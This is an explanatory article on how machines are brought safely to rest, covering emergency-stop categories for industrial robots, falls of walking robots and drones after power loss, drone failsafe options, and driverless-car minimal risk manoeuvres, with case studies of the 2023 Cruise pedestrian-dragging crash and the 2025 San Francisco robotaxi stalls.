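The reason for the limit is that the robot's controls may be faulty when somebody presses the button. The controller may have crashed, a sensor may be giving the wrong angle, or the program may contain a mistake. A category 2 stop would leave the motors powered and rely on the same controls to keep them still. Removing the power prevents a faulty controller from moving anything. *Stop Categories* adds that leaving a machine under power exposes its user to all the hazards of the power being on.

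After an emergency stop, people may also approach the machine in ways they otherwise would not, to free a colleague or clear a jam, and they may stay for a long time. Unlike a powered motor, a closed brake holds the arm during that time without a working controller.

ISO requires an emergency stop to halt hazardous movements "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". To achieve this, the designer may choose the deceleration rate, the stop category and the order in which parts of the machine shut down. Some auxiliary equipment may need to keep running. ISO's examples include the magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place while a machine cuts or grinds it. If the emergency stop switched off an electromagnetic chuck while the workpiece was still spinning, the workpiece could fly off.

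The emergency stop may even start a movement. ISO mentions that the function can reverse motion to reduce harm. This is useful when rollers have drawn in a worker's hand, because stopping them would leave the hand inside.

ISO also requires the machine to be designed so that a person can decide to press the button without considering what will happen as a result. The designer therefore has to account for gravity, momentum and workpieces before the machine goes into service, and choose how much of the factory the button stops. The button normally stops the whole machine, but ISO allows exceptions where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards.

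Category 2 is for ordinary stops. *Stop Category*, from the German sensor maker wenglor, restricts it to changes of operating mode and rules it out when there is danger. Control Design, an American trade magazine, gives the examples of a stopped machine whose hydraulic oil must keep circulating and a drive that an operator wants to move by hand in small steps. In both examples, removing the power would make the next movement slower or impossible to start.

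### Standing still with the power on

When a worker has to load a part into a robot's gripper every 30 seconds, for example, the robot often keeps its power while the worker stands next to it. Switching the motors off each time would wear out the brakes and slow the work, so the arm stops, holds its pose while the worker is in its space, and resumes when the worker has left.

Older documents call this a safety-rated monitored stop and class it as a type of human-robot collaboration. Robotics Center's glossary entry *Safety-Rated Monitored Stop* describes a robot that holds its position while a safety system monitors the positions and speeds of its joints. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 allowed a category 2 stop for this purpose and required a category 0 stop if the arm moved unintentionally or the monitoring failed.

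ISO published new editions of both parts of the standard in February 2025. In Part 1, it renamed the function monitored-standstill and moved it from the collaboration types to a list of general safety functions. ISO also dropped the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. According to Mitsubishi Electric, Part 2, which covers whole installations, requires monitored standstill only in particular scenarios, such as a collaborative application in which the arm has to stop completely.

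The EU's Machinery Directive already had a concept for this, the operational stop, which leaves the actuators' energy supply on and must therefore be monitored and maintained. In the European edition of the new Part 1, ISO (2025) matches this requirement to the clause on protective stops, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers.

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume they meet the directive's requirements on the points the standards cover. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the US national standard for industrial robots is now an adaptation of the same two documents.

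The 2025 edition also gives ordinary stopping, such as at the end of a shift, its own safety function, called the normal stop. IBF Solutions describes it as a stop that should not unintentionally release the load. A gripper that opens when it loses power would not meet that requirement, and neither would the gate in Jang and colleagues' study that freezes the arm with its gripper open. The normal stop is also meant to keep workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

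By default, the protective stop in new installations must be more reliable than the emergency stop. IBF Solutions lists performance level d for the protective stop and c for the emergency stop, on a scale from a to e. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level c less than three. This fits ISO's treatment of the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which must not replace other safeguards. Workers who load parts rely on the protective stop hundreds of times a day but may never press the emergency stop.

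The monitoring also has to detect when a person is there. In the slides, Hoffmann asks which performance level a depth camera and a neural network that locates people would reach, and says that good solutions which work 99.9 percent of the time "are not good enough here". A system that missed one approach in a thousand would fail within days at a station where a worker steps in hundreds of times a shift.

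### A robot on a slope

One robot's emergency stop keeps the motors powered after they stop turning. *Emergency Stop Button*, from the documentation of the South Korean robot maker ROBOTIS, states that pressing the button stops all drive motors immediately but maintains torque "so the robot does not slide on slopes". To release the stop, the user twists the button until it pops up.

On a slope of 5 degrees, a robot whose wheels turn freely accelerates at about 0.86 m/s². After two seconds it has rolled 1.7 m and is moving at 1.7 m/s, faster than most people walk. If the emergency stop let the wheels turn freely, pressing it to protect someone downhill would make things worse.

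Keeping the torque on prevents this, provided that the motors hold a position. If they only damped their speed toward zero, the robot would creep downhill, just as the example link sank under a zero-velocity command. By IEC's definitions, a stop that leaves the power on resembles category 2, which an emergency stop may not use. The ROBOTIS design meets ISO's requirement that a stop create no additional hazard on a slope, but it loses the independence from the controller that the limit to categories 0 and 1 provides. If someone presses the button because the motor controller is faulty, that same controller has to hold the robot. The holding torque also drains the battery, and once it is empty the robot can roll away with nobody near the button.

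A spring-closed parking brake on the wheels would resolve the conflict. The motors could stop the robot before the brake closes and the power goes off, which is an ordinary category 1 stop that works on level ground and on slopes. The brake adds weight, cost and one more part to test. A gear with enough friction to resist turning from the wheel side would have a similar effect. Without either, the designer has to choose between a robot that may roll and a robot whose standstill depends on its electronics. The right choice depends on where people will use the robot, since removing the torque is harmless on a flat warehouse floor.

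### Choosing a stop

Engineers therefore choose a stop for each machine, and often for each hazard on it, through a risk assessment. They list what could hurt somebody, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare how the available stops would change it. Control Design's examples show how far the answers differ:

- In a fire, a category 0 stop is right, since electrical power is itself a hazard there and people need to get out.
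- A cold mill, which rolls sheet metal under high tension, needs a category 1 stop that reduces the tension gradually. Cutting the power would leave the sheet under tension, and it could break.
- High-speed printing presses and driverless carts in warehouses slow down under control before they lose power, the presses to protect plates and paper and the carts to reduce the risk of collisions.

A cold mill is not in a neutral state when it is off, because the strip still stores enough energy to injure people even with the motors unpowered and nothing moving. A category 0 stop leaves this energy in place, and the motors have to do more work to remove it.

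A serious argument for using category 0 wherever possible is that it is the simplest stop to verify. An inspector can press the button and check that the motors have no power. The result does not depend on software, sensor accuracy or the condition of a controller that may have caused the emergency. A category 1 stop adds a period in which the machine still has power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a drive manual, warns that the controlled stop in this sequence is not safety-relevant, so people cannot rely on the deceleration working.

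The added period can cause harm. Suppose a fault drives the example link sideways with the motor's full 60 N m, and the drive removes the torque 0.1 seconds after somebody presses the button. If the link was at rest when the button was pressed, it has turned 21 degrees by then, and the weight is moving at 3 m/s. A category 0 stop at the moment of pressing would have kept the link at rest.

A category 1 stop also ends with the removal of power, on a timer if need be, so if the deceleration fails, the worst result is a late category 0 stop. Designers can keep the delay short. They can also use SS1-r, which removes the torque as soon as the speed departs from the planned curve, but this requires a reliable speed measurement and therefore more parts to verify.

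An inspector who checks that the motors have no power has tested the electrical circuit but learned little about where a raised arm will end up. On a gravity-loaded axis, that depends on the brake, its closing delay and its wear, none of which the check covers. The same Schneider Electric manual warns users to stay out of the machine's zone while an axis coasts to a stop and to make sure the coasting endangers no people or material. Someone has to establish that for each machine, which is easy where friction stops the machine quickly and nothing can fall, and there category 0 keeps its advantage. On a robot that holds 50 kg above a workbench, the inspector has to test the brakes under load whichever category the designer has chosen.

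## Walking robots and drones when the power is cut

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so cutting its power can drop the arm but cannot topple the machine. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, and a drone stays in the air only because its propellers keep pushing air down. Cutting the power immediately, as in a category 0 stop, makes both fall.

### Standing still on two legs

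A machine is statically stable if it stays upright without any control. Its centre of mass must lie above the area that its feet or wheels enclose, and its legs must not give way. A table and a four-wheeled cart are both statically stable. A humanoid robot has small feet and a high centre of mass, and its hips, knees and ankles bend when the motors stop driving them, so it can fall.

Balance would be a problem even with stiff hips and knees. Suppose a robot has a mass of 80 kg, all of it 0.9 m above the ankles, and the ankles turn freely. Once the robot leans by a small angle $\theta$, gravity tips it further:

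$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{h}\,\theta$$

Here $h$ is the height of the mass. The robot accelerates more the further it leans, and the lean soon doubles every 0.2 seconds. A robot that starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree reaches almost 10 degrees after 0.9 seconds. If it falls stiffly, its mass hits the floor at about 4 m/s.

Holding position at the ankles keeps the robot upright only if the ankles are stiff enough. Gravity's torque grows by 706 N m for each radian of lean, so the two ankles together need a stiffness above 706 N m/rad. If each had the 200 N m/rad that held up the example link, their combined stiffness would be 400 N m/rad, and the robot would topple.

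Stiffer ankles have another limit, because a robot cannot push on the floor beyond its toes. If the feet reach 15 cm in front of the ankles, the ankles can produce at most 118 N m of torque (the robot's weight of 785 N times 0.15 m), which balances a lean of 9.6 degrees. If the robot leans further, its heels lift and it falls over its toes, however strong its motors are.

Motion reduces the same margin. In this model, a body moving forward at speed $v$ can stop without a step only if its foot extends at least $v\sqrt{h/g}$ in front of its centre of mass. At 0.5 m/s, slower than most people walk, that distance is 15 cm.

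The controller of a standing humanoid measures the robot's lean and corrects it many times a second, by shifting the pressure under the feet or by stepping. Freezing the joints prevents both corrections. According to UBTECH's *Precautions*, part of the manual for a research humanoid, one button on the remote control freezes every joint, and a standing robot then needs outside help to avoid falling.

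A four-legged robot's centre of mass sits well inside its feet, so it would stay standing without power if its knees locked. On many of these robots, though, the motors hold the knees, so the legs fold when the power is cut. Unitree's *B1 User Manual* (2022) warns that a standing B1, a large quadruped, "will shoot flat on the ground" after a forced shutdown.

### A safety standard for robots that have to balance

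When ISO proposed a new standard for robots that balance themselves, it explained why the existing standards did not fit. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, defines a robot with "actively controlled stability" as one that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The drafters based it on what happens when the power is cut because they could not agree on a shape. Carole Franklin, who works on the project, directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she said that the industry finds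 it hard to agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels.

The standard applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots in homes, robots that people ride or wear, robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, and anything that flies. A second part will cover installing the robots in a particular application.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, which would put publication around May 2028. Franklin counted more than 120 experts from 17 countries. European standards bodies opened a parallel project in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. By June 2026 ISO had moved the text from working draft to committee draft and opened it for comment by committee members. The text still needs a wider vote and final approval, and ISO appears to have announced no later stage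 by early December 2026.

China may get binding rules sooner. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced plans for mandatory national standards on humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The ministry is asking for comments on whether to start the projects, so no requirements for stopping exist yet.

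People close to the ISO project have said more about the difficulty of stopping than about how to solve it. Franklin said the standard must address the hazard of falls after a loss of power. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, whose colleague Kevin Reese leads the project, told a trade show in 2025 that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to Tech Briefs (2025). Nathan Bivans, who sits on the American committee that advises ISO, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may make matters worse, because the robot can no longer catch itself or go down under control. He recommends layered responses instead, which are close to what is sold by FORT Robotics, the safety controller company where he is chief technology officer.

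The finished standard may not specify a single way of stopping. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes the drafting group's aim as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the drafting.

### What the stop buttons do now

Until a standard exists, each manufacturer decides for itself. Boston Dynamics offers both main options on Spot, its four-legged robot. In the company's *E-Stop Service*, the stop level CUT removes motor power immediately, while SETTLE_THEN_CUT has the robot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop and encourages programmers to use the gentler level where possible.

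Spot also responds to missing messages in two ways. A program controls its motion by repeatedly sending commands that soon expire, so if the program crashes, the robot stops moving. A program can also be responsible for checking in with the emergency-stop service by answering each coded challenge before a deadline. If those answers stop, the robot turns off its motors. Sending nothing can therefore leave the robot standing or make it drop, depending on which messages are missing.

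Other makers damp the joints, so the legs fold slowly. A body that falls freely through half a metre lands at 3.1 m/s after a third of a second. If damping stretches the descent to two seconds, the body comes down at about 0.25 m/s. But damped legs cannot hold a pose, and they sink as the example link does under a zero-velocity command.

On the RBQ, a South Korean quadruped, the button on the robot's rear triggers this damping, while the "Emergency" button in the control app cuts power to all motors. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the legs do not lock automatically when the power is cut, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor. The company tells users to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching, and to allow up to about a metre for the robot to stop, even on flat ground.

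Damping does less for a robot on two legs. It slows the folding of the joints, but a robot that tips over the edge of its feet pivots where they meet the floor, and no motor there can resist the fall. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the German distributor of Unitree's 35 kg humanoid, tells operators to switch the robot to damping in an emergency, and it will then "slowly fall to the ground". For an ordinary shutdown from standing, the manual calls for a person to hold the robot by the shoulders and between the legs, because it will lose its balance in the same mode. The manual recommends shutting the robot down in a chair or hanging from a frame instead.

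AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* for the X2 humanoid recommends damping and then zero torque when people have time to support the robot, and zero torque right away for an immediate stop. UBTECH instead tells users to freeze the joints from the remote control first, then press the button on the robot's back to cut the power if that does not work in time. A robot falls over stiffly if its joints are frozen and crumples if its power is cut.

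Damping often depends on the same software that may have failed. Menlo's humanoid robot, Asimov, enters a damping mode by default after a fault such as an overheated motor, or when a motion program sends nothing for 200 milliseconds. But Menlo's *Robot Control* calls the mode "not an emergency-stop system" and requires a separate hardware stop.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, relied on an external safety controller and fell whenever it lost communication with that controller. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. A two-legged robot has to end the controlled phase of such a stop in a posture that holds without power, or it will still fall once power is cut. Agility still keeps every Digit in the field behind barriers, away from workers.

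### Falling on purpose

Sometimes no halt is possible, for instance because a knee motor has failed in mid-step. Several groups therefore try to control the fall itself.

Company proposals offer little evidence. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a product for "Safe Guided Falling", in which the motor drives damp the joints while a safety controller calculates where the body is going, but it gives no measurements. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, said that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

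*SafeFall* (2025) combines two neural networks. The first monitors the robot's state for an unavoidable fall. The second, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, stays inactive until the first detects one. Its training reward accounts for likely damage to particular components as well as impact force. Tests on a full-scale humanoid covered forward, backward and sideways falls, including one in which a rope tripped the robot as it ran at 3 m/s.

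In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot learned to form a triangle with its upper arms, which spreads the impact over several motors, and to spread its legs to lower its centre of mass. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft protective padding with a policy that turns the padded parts towards the floor. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to fall, so the researchers trained the policy to imitate example motions. The robot then fell repeatedly without structural damage, though the researchers expect to need many more examples before it can handle varied situations.

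A policy like *SafeFall*'s needs advance warning of a fall. A scoping review, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), reports that an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues predicts a loss of stability more than a second ahead. The 80 kg robot takes about that long to go from a 1-degree lean to one its ankles cannot correct.

These policies learn mainly to limit damage to the robot, which can put people nearby at risk. Spreading the legs softens the impact but covers more floor, and a robot that twists to land on its padding may twist towards someone. Reger's proposal, that the robot collapse like an imploding building, is the only one of these that aims to keep the fall within the robot's own footprint, and it has the least public evidence. The simplest remedy is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in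 a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot will not fall.

### Hovering uses power

A standing robot can at least sit down. A drone in flight has nothing under it, and staying where it is costs energy. A hovering drone has to keep accelerating air downwards, and the least power this takes is

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{T^3}{2\rho A}}$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area the propellers sweep. For a 1.5 kg drone with four 25 cm propellers, that comes to about 80 W. If the motors and propellers waste half of what they draw, the drone needs 160 W, and a 50 watt-hour battery lasts 19 minutes. If the motors stop at a height of 30 m, the drone hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at up to 24 m/s.

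PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilot programs, let users choose in advance what the drone will do when something fails. Both call this a failsafe. On loss of the data link to the ground, the choices in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* include holding position, returning, landing and disarming, which stops the motors. Each takes different things for granted:

| Failsafe | Position sensing | Battery | Ground |
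|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: hover in place | must work, or the drone drifts with the wind | enough to wait until a person takes over | irrelevant until the drone comes down |
| Return: fly to the launch point | must work, and the launch point must be on record | enough for the whole trip, wind included | a clear route and a clear launch point |
| Land: descend on the spot | useful, since without it the drone drifts as it descends | enough for the descent | flat, dry and empty |
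| Cut the motors | none | none | nobody below |

The current guide, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, combines the first option with the others. For most failures, the drone by default holds its position for a set number of seconds before carrying out the chosen action, which gives the user time to notice and take over. Waiting uses little of the battery's charge at the start of a flight, about 2.7 watt-hours a minute for the example drone, but it is a bad idea when the battery is what failed.

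Returning to the launch point is the most demanding choice. The example drone needs about 4.6 watt-hours, or 9 percent of its battery, to fly back 600 m at 10 m/s and descend 30 m at 0.7 m/s. From 2.4 km away, it needs a quarter of its battery. A fixed battery threshold for returning can therefore be higher than necessary near the launch point and too low farther out. Landing on the spot takes 4 percent of the battery at any distance, but the drone may be over a lake or a road.

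Some failures also prevent a drone from using its fallback actions. A drone with a poor position estimate cannot reliably hold or return, and PX4 has a separate failsafe for this condition. In ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, one way of returning depends on a stored record of positions, and if the record is full, the drone lands instead. ArduPilot also has an option that disarms the motors in the air, which its documentation describes as dangerous and wrong for most cases.

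Under ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a drone that loses its pilot's signal can be set to land, return or "do nothing", and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives the same choice when the ground station has been silent for 5 seconds. "Do nothing" means that the failsafe takes no action. The propellers keep turning, and a drone on a programmed mission continues it, which may take the drone away from its pilot.

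The effect of a cut also depends on the aircraft. An older version of the PX4 guide, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, distinguishes killing the motors from termination, which turns off the controllers and sets every output to a preset value. Those values might let a fixed-wing aeroplane glide to safety, but a quadcopter cannot glide.

### The way to a rest state

Once Spot is sitting on a level floor, or a drone has landed on flat ground, sending no command, sending zero torque, keeping still and switching off all have the same result, as they do on a board of squares. Before then their results differ, and the machine has to act to reach a state where it can stop acting. Stopping is a manoeuvre that takes several seconds, and it can fail if the machine lacks energy, control or a place to sit or land.

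A walking robot or drone must reach a safe position before its battery runs out. UBTECH tells users to secure the robot to a stand before a long standby, because it may shut itself down on a low battery and fall. Unitree has the B1 lie down for the same reason. A drone must start its descent while it still has enough charge to land.

Control is harder to guarantee, because the controller may be what failed. Cutting the power after a time limit, whether or not the robot has sat down, works for a quadruped that is only walking in the wrong direction. It helps little when a biped's balance controller has failed, because the robot will have fallen before a two-second limit runs out. A separate, simpler fallback controller could sit the robot down, but someone would have to show that it works from any posture in which the main controller might fail.

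Whether a robot can rest safely without power depends on the ground as well as the machine. The RBQ can lie safely unpowered in a corridor but can slide on a wet ramp. A robot halfway up a staircase may have nowhere to sit, so its stopping procedure has to include walking to the next landing.

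## A driverless car that has to give up driving

A driverless car is safe to leave alone once it is parked with its brake on. But parking takes time, and a car parked in the wrong place can block an ambulance or cause a crash. A car that has to give up driving therefore needs a way to stop and a safe place to do it.

### A moving car without commands

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a level road when its computer stops sending commands. If the motor neither drives nor brakes the wheels, only the tyres' rolling resistance and the air slow the car:

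$$m\,\dot{v} = -\left(c_r\,m\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,C_dA\,v^2\right)$$

With typical values ($c_r = 0.01$ for the tyres, $\rho = 1.2$ kg/m³ for the air and a drag area $C_dA$ of 0.6 m²), the car at first loses only 0.31 m/s every second. It rolls for 2.4 km, which takes more than three minutes. Many electric cars brake with their motors when the accelerator is released, so in those cars a command of zero slows the car down.

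Steering has the same problem. If the wheels point straight ahead in a bend of radius $R = 500$ m, the car drifts about $s^2/2R$ from the middle of its lane after a distance $s$. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 28 m, in less than a second. Holding the last steering angle keeps the car in its lane only until the road straightens, and then it leaves on the other side just as quickly.

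The car therefore has to brake, which is also risky. At 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it stops in 56 m. If another car follows 30 m behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the two collide at a speed difference of 12 m/s. At 3 m/s² the first car needs 150 m to stop, but the driver behind has ample room.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, recalled 1,194 vehicles to correct a braking fault of this kind. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the software could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

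### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 in its document J3016. A level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas and weather its designers built it for. A level 5 system has no such limits.

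J3016 also defines the minimal risk condition, the state a car ends up in when it has to abandon a trip. As the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates the definition, a user or an automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed".

Who has to bring the car to a safe stop depends on its level of automation. Some level 3 systems can stop on a clear shoulder by themselves but cannot guarantee it everywhere, according to notes from SAE International's *J3016* reproduced by Connected Automated Driving. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must do it, according to Stanford Law School's CIS (2022). The 2016 edition of *J3016*, since replaced, gives the example of a driverless city car that has a system failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder,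 parks and summons help.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. It is only a stable stop meant to make a crash less likely, and J3016 disclaims any scope over safety. Under the UN guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. How it gets there may vary with the situation and the system.

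UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 22 January 2021, sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, after at least 10 seconds the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill. In the basic form of the manoeuvre, the car stays in its lane and aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

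The first version of the regulation limited the function to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. In 2021 a UN working party received a proposal to permit lane changes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The higher speed makes stopping in the lane much more dangerous. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 136 m to avoid a stationary car, compared with 42 m at 60 km/h. If the car has stopped just beyond a crest, the driver may not see it from that far away.

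### Lane, shoulder or next exit

The safer the stopping place is for other road users, the more a failing car has to be able to do to reach it.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and sets requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, but on the bend described above, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² without steering ends up about 3 m from the middle of its lane. An in-lane stop also needs working steering and some knowledge of where the lane is.

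To reach the shoulder, the car also has to confirm that there is one and that nothing is in the way. Continuing to an exit 2 km away takes two minutes at 60 km/h, and during that time the car needs nearly all the abilities it needed before the fault.

The right choice therefore depends on what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow city shuttle might stop at once if its forward lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, is damaged.

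### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against a red light and stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, which had no one on board. The Nissan's driver fled.

Much of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical cause. Cruise published the Exponent report with redactions. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline:

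| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
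| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a wheel on her leg |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 6 m at speeds of up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), its software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put after a collision, depending on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. That evening the software located the woman at the car's side instead of in front of it. According to the passages of Exponent's report that Luu quotes, this led to a "less severe collision response", pulling over, instead of an emergency stop. An error in the car's map also contributed. Cruise acknowledged that the car was already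 in the outermost lane but that the software did not recognise this. Pulling over would therefore have gained little even after an ordinary side impact.

The software never detected that someone was under the car. According to Luu's notes, it ended the manoeuvre because one wheel was spinning against her leg while the others were not, and it misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel speed sensor. If it had not ended the manoeuvre, the car could have gone as far as 30 m.

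Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Emergency responders later asked the staff to keep it where it was until the woman was freed. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something it presumes to be a person should wait for remote staff before it moves. He repeats the point in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) and adds that a safety driver on board could also have prevented the dragging. According to Exponent's figures, the car would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

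Cruise had faced intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman also suggests that it designed the car to clear the lane by itself to reduce such complaints. Neither report reached this conclusion.

Cruise's handling of the crash made the consequences worse. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise (2024), but the company relied on a video to show the dragging and did not point it out. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV wrote that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

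Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs by December, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US road safety regulator NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice announced a further $500,000 payment in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

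Cruise stated that the corrected software would have kept the car still on 2 October. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had shut down. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians in the data it analysed, three of them with injuries. The recall changed how the software responds to such a collision, but the company closed before the change had much of a record on public roads.

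### Robotaxis in a power cut

Stopped robotaxis were already a problem in San Francisco before the Cruise collision. In the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

The largest case came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo, the city's main robotaxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting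 cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 500 cars each meet a dark signal every three minutes, and 20 remote workers each need one minute to answer a request. If the cars ask for help at one signal in ten, the workers receive about 16 requests a minute and can keep up. If the cars ask at one signal in five, the queue grows until only 300 cars are still moving, because 300 cars generate the 20 requests a minute that the workers can answer. The other 200 are stopped for an average of ten minutes each. Doubling the share of signals at which cars ask for help has raised the number of stationary cars about twelvefold.

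The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way.

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services that day, according to a report by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, on a hearing held on 2 March 2026. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

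The authority also counted more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars, which is hard to reconcile with reported fleet sizes. Waymo's US fleet was just over 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas, according to World Auto Forum, and Fortune put the San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. The authority may have counted stops rather than separate cars.

Waymo paused its service that day and had the cars pull over and park before they returned to their depots in waves. It then gave its software information about regional outages so that cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the hearing it apologised and described better training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would add capacity. Officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour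 to respond in one case. California's Public Utilities Commission said after the outage that it was looking into the stalls, but appears to have announced no finding since.

### Stay or move

Whether a car should stay put, as the Cruise case suggests, or get out of the way, as the power cut suggests, depends on what it is uncertain about.

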